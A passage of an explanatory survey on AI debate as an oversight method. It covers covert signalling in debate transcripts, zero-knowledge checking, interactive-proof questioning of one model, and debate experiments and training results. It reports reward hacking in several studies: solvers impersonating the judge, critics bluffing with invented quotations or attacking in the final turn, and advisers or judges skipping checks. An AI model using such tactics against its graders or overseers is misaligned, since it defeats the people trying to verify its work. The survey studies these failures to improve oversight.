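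The amount of information conveyed grows with the square of the shift and can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so an adviser that halves its shifts needs four times as many rounds to convey the same amount. A long debate can convey a lot even when every statement is accurate enough to pass. This is the amount someone could learn from the transcript, and the judge might not notice it.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the challenger look for persistent deviations across a window of rounds. This gives the judge more work and limits the strategy they studied, but it doesn't guarantee that the transcript reveals nothing else.

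### Checking an answer without seeing the evidence

Sometimes the overseer shouldn't see the evidence. For example, an employer may need to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights, but has no right to see the medical records. Cryptographers call a check zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing except that the claim is true. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge check works for every task that depends on an outside judgement or measurement, even if the overseer can spend as long on the check as the original task took.

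The other example, a drug company with a secret molecule, helps explain why. Suppose the company claims the molecule passes every laboratory test. If a potential partner can learn nothing about one molecule from the results for another, the partner has to ask for results on the secret molecule itself, which means revealing its structure. The formal proof uses an oracle with random answers so that there are no patterns to exploit.

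Adding a second debater doesn't help. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it. If only the honest one knows it, the same proof shows that in some cases either the opponent or the judge can recover it.

Chiesa and colleagues avoid the problem by having the source of each judgement digitally sign its answer. A doctor could answer questions about the records and sign the answers, and the AI system could then prove to the employer that genuine answers support its conclusion, without revealing those answers. This works for any such task if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. It doesn't require an honest opponent or a stable argument, and the overseer can check the proof quickly.

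This scheme splits the judge's role between the employer and the doctor. The employer's part is carried out by a program that makes no mistakes. The doctor sees the private questions, and must sign only genuine answers and keep the signing key safe. A signature proves who gave an answer, but the doctor's opinion may still be mistaken.

### Questioning a single model

Most people who use an AI adviser have only one system to talk to. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models this case on interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Unlike the debate theorems, the paper's theorem allows for a person who makes mistakes while checking.

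The person asks for a detail, checks it, and moves on to another. Each passed check adds evidence for the claim. A fluent explanation adds none unless it leads to a check that a false claim might fail. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance, and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out.

One example is a conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 50 requirements and breaks one, checking one requirement at random exposes the conflict 2% of the time. Other errors are easier to expose. Suppose the organiser wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, the model answers a fair question adequately 99% of the time, and the organiser checks a true answer correctly 99% of the time.

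| Chance that a false claim passes one check | Checks needed | Chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 75% |
| 98% | 149 | 5% |

Each additional check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail by accident. In the second row, the organiser would do better to check all 50 requirements once.

Several small checks can be more reliable than one big one, because people make fewer mistakes on them. In one example, Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to check the product of two large tables of numbers that take the same total effort. Five small random checks meet their standards for both kinds of error, while multiplying the tables again by hand doesn't. However, Zhang and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, how hard each task is for a person.

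The method works whatever strategy the model uses, but someone has to supply a limit on how often a false claim can pass a check. For a schedule, choosing the requirements to check at random provides this limit. The manager has no such limit for the claim "this service is safe to release", because she doesn't know how many of the questions she might ask would expose a defect.

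## Experiments on debate

Most theorems about debate assume that the debaters always make their best move and that the judge never makes a mistake. Experiments use language models and ordinary people instead, and count how often the judge is right on questions with known answers.

In a typical experiment, two copies of a strong AI model argue in front of a judge, who is either a weaker model or a person without expert knowledge. Researchers compare the judge's accuracy with that in two simpler arrangements. In one, the judge answers without help. In the other, called consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer unopposed. If judges do better with debate than without help, the arguments were useful, and if they also do better than with consultancy, having an opponent was useful too.

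Consultancy can be an unfairly weak baseline for debate, because researchers often make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. If it agreed equally often whether the consultant was right or wrong, it would be right only half the time. The researchers trained the judge on human verdicts to make consultancy a stronger baseline. Other researchers use open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, as the manager's adviser does.

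### When the judge can't see the text

Many early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts such as science-fiction stories. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help human judges answer them. Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success when only the debaters could read the story. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were GPT-4.

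In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid the story from the judge but used stronger models as debaters. Debate helped both human and model judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Human judges did better than model judges in every setup.

These gains may come from debaters quoting evidence the judge can't see, rather than from better judgement. Suppose a judge who can't read a story has to decide why its captain abandoned his ship, and page 30 says that he had been bribed. The judge mainly needs somebody to quote page 30, and an opposing debater has a reason to do so. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that part of it came from retrieving evidence.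 Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested weak model judges on maths, coding and logic problems with nothing hidden, and found smaller gains over consultancy.

The manager is somewhere in between, since she can open any of the 200 files but hasn't read them. A debater who showed her the faulty line would save her a lot of work, even if the debate didn't improve her judgement of that line.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

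Elasky and colleagues hid no information from their judges. One model, the proposer, solved a problem. A critic read the solution and agreed or disagreed with it, both argued their case over two rounds, and the judge decided whether the solution was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

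They scored judges by macro-F1, because a judge who accepts everything can have high accuracy when most solutions are right. For each kind of solution, right or wrong,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 for right solutions | F1 for wrong solutions | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
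| Accepts all 100 | 70% | 0.82 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Accepts 63 of the 70 right ones, rejects 18 of the 30 wrong ones | 81% | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The researchers tested five pairs of models. They also checked how often a judge that gave a correct verdict had worked through the problem for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's gain in macro-F1 over consultancy, in points | Judge did its own checking: consultancy | Judge did its own checking: debate |
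|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the last two rows could be chance. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the 14-point gain on code fell to 7.3 points because the judge did better under consultancy. In the three successful pairs, the judge accepted a share of wrong solutions that was 7 to 10 percentage points lower under debate, and it did not reject many more right ones. Accepting wrong solutions is the more useful error to reduce in training, because it rewards the model for producing them.

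Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the last two pairs, where the critic was about as good as the judge and the judge often just summarised the disagreement. In the other three, the judge ended up within three points of the critic's score, so it seems to have used nearly all the useful information in the critic's arguments.

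Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairs, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same whether judges saw only the opening statements or the whole debate. For a single decision, the manager could therefore ask for one critique and no rebuttals.

The two conditions come from only five pairs, and Elasky and colleagues call them a hypothesis. A property unrelated to the result would still rank the three successful pairs above the other two one time in ten. The researchers considered at least four properties, including the judge's own skill at the task, which didn't fit. With four unrelated properties, the chance that at least one would fit is about 34%. Because the two conditions always held or failed together, the results can't show whether both are necessary.

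Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal give another account of the work in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, where they add maths problems and say that the judge has to be above some threshold of ability. One reader objected that each debater came from the same family of models as its judge. Related models may understand each other unusually well, or they may miss the same errors. The researchers thought shared blind spots more likely and planned to test mixed pairs.

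### People who start with the wrong belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with a total of 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research.

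Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. They also tested AI judges with and without instructions to hold such a belief. The AI results in this table are from judges without those instructions.

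| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, majority vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Groups of people, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The 16-point improvement after debate is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The percentages imply a group of about 92 people, too few to show that 57.6% is better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started lower than the consultancy group. If some participants guessed both times, their second guesses alone would have moved the group towards 50%. The two groups finished about nine points apart, which could easily be chance with groups of this size.

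Of the participants who had read a debate on the question they were judging, 61.3% were right, compared with 75% of the roughly one in four who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. An overseer could therefore accept verdicts from confident judges and send the rest to someone else. Confidence was a less useful guide in the experiments on confirmation bias, where research made people surer of wrong answers too.

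Debate had mixed effects on the AI judges. It clearly helped GPT-5.2 and clearly hurt Gemma-3-4B, while the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Three other commercial models showed no significant change. Many of these judges probably knew the facts from their training data, so they had little to learn. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate and rose from 11% to 21% after consultancy. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect how the model follows instructions more than how it changes its mind.

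The study's measure of the gap between debater and judge is also crude. Carro and colleagues treat Claude Opus 4.5 as the more capable side because it ranks higher on general benchmarks, but those rankings don't show how much more it knew about mirror life than a particular judge did. The researchers suggest that debate may work best when the gap is neither very small nor very large, but they didn't vary the gap directly. They also wrote the statements themselves, and no outside expert checked them.

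### Systematic errors and juries

Predictable mistakes by the judge matter much more than random ones, because a debater can learn to exploit them. Suppose one judge gets a random 10% of claims wrong. Another gets only 1% wrong, but always because she believes that checking the first account in a batch covers the others. The second judge is more accurate on randomly chosen claims, but in a debate that narrows to a single claim, a dishonest debater can try to steer every argument towards batches and win there.

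According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) makes this general argument and proposes juries as a possible remedy. If five judges each err independently 10% of the time, a majority is wrong only 0.9% of the time. As with AI critics, this works only if the jurors have different weaknesses, and copies of one model may not.

Carro and colleagues' results fit this argument fairly well. Voting gave the best results among people, and the gain was about what independent errors would produce. If three people are each right 61.3% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 67% of the time. The researchers calculated the votes from answers they had already collected. Letting people discuss the debate before giving their final answer did not improve the results.

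Juries of AI models didn't reliably improve on single judges, and seven models did no better than three. Discussion made some juries worse. In three-member juries of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, the only judge given the true belief abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time, while the only judge given the false belief switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time. When the jurors were different models with different invented backgrounds, such judges abandoned the right answer 18.7% of the time and switched to it 25.8% of the time. Requiring the copies to agree reduced their accuracy from 49% to 44%, while discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-member juries from 58% to 64%. The mixed juries varied both the model and the background, so the study can't show which helped.

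### Training models to debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but most experiments only ask existing models to debate. Training is a harder test because it gives the debaters thousands of attempts to learn what fools the judge. When a model learns to exploit errors in its grader instead of doing the task better, researchers call it reward hacking.

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated training with less compute by generating up to 20 answers and keeping the one that did best with the judge. On ten coding questions, when there was no critic, selecting answers this way made the judge accept more answers even though fewer were correct. Adding a critic removed this effect. Also selecting the most effective critiques brought only small gains, which could be due to chance.

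Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained the debaters in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. In one role they solved competition maths problems, and in the other they criticised the solutions. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. The solutions improved more than under consultancy, but less than when the researchers trained on the correct answers.

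But the judge got worse, increasingly rejecting correct solutions as the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to say at first that the solution looked right, then attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which rewarded the critic only for rejections and gave it the last word.

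The solver can still learn from a judge this bad. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, it rejects nearly everything, but a correct solution still gets five times as much reward on average. The judge would be much less useful to a manager who wanted to use its verdicts on actual releases. Wells and colleagues ran each version only once and put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts, so they present the results as an illustration.

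Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, got a better result with stronger models and harder problems. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to be both solver and critic, and left the judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, unchanged. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

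Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge, and its scores kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for training on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak. This matters more, because without an answer key a developer can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

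Some of this stability may come from slower training. To keep the two roles stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters and trained the solver on only about half of each batch, which gave it less opportunity to learn tricks. Their statistical analysis of the higher peak also treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, which they admit makes the result look too certain.

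The critic had a strict word limit because, in early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. The critic was told to be honest and to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only for rejections, and by late in training it rarely conceded.

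They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or claiming that the solver had misread the question. A program could catch invented quotations by searching the solution for them, but it couldn't catch every bluff.

Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge. In early tests with the normal judge, a reply made no difference. Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals add nothing may therefore hold for a single verdict from a capable judge but not for training with a weak one.

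The studies disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found that debate with an untrained critic did no better than using no critic, while Gould and colleagues gained little by improving their critic. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions itself. A critic may learn to win against a judge more easily than it learns to inform one.

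### Whether debate would expose skipped work

Neither Elasky and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues measured whether an adviser had done the work it claimed. Their judges decided only whether an answer was right, and a careless adviser is often right. Suppose 5% of releases are defective, the critic finds 80% of the defective ones, and the manager believes the critic in 90% of those cases. If the critic never wins with a false objection, an adviser who approves every release without reading it loses only when the critic finds a real defect and convinces the manager, which happens in 3.6% of debates.

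A judge can skip work too. The gpt-oss judge checked the problem for itself far less often when a critic joined in. A manager who reads a confident critique may also stop looking at the code. She could test for this by mixing in false critiques and counting how many she or her AI judge accepts.

The two systems could also debate the claim "all 200 files reviewed". A critic with access to the record could name one file the adviser never opened, and the manager could confirm it in a minute. This would probably work well, but a script that compares the file names with the log would do the same job for less money, and debate couldn't change its result.

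Debate would be more valuable for checking work that leaves no trace in the record, such as comparing the permission rules with a specification the adviser had already opened. But the critic can no more see whether the adviser made that comparison than the manager can. The critic could make the comparison itself and report a mismatch, which would show that the adviser missed something. If the critic found no mismatch, the manager still wouldn't know whether the adviser had made the comparison.
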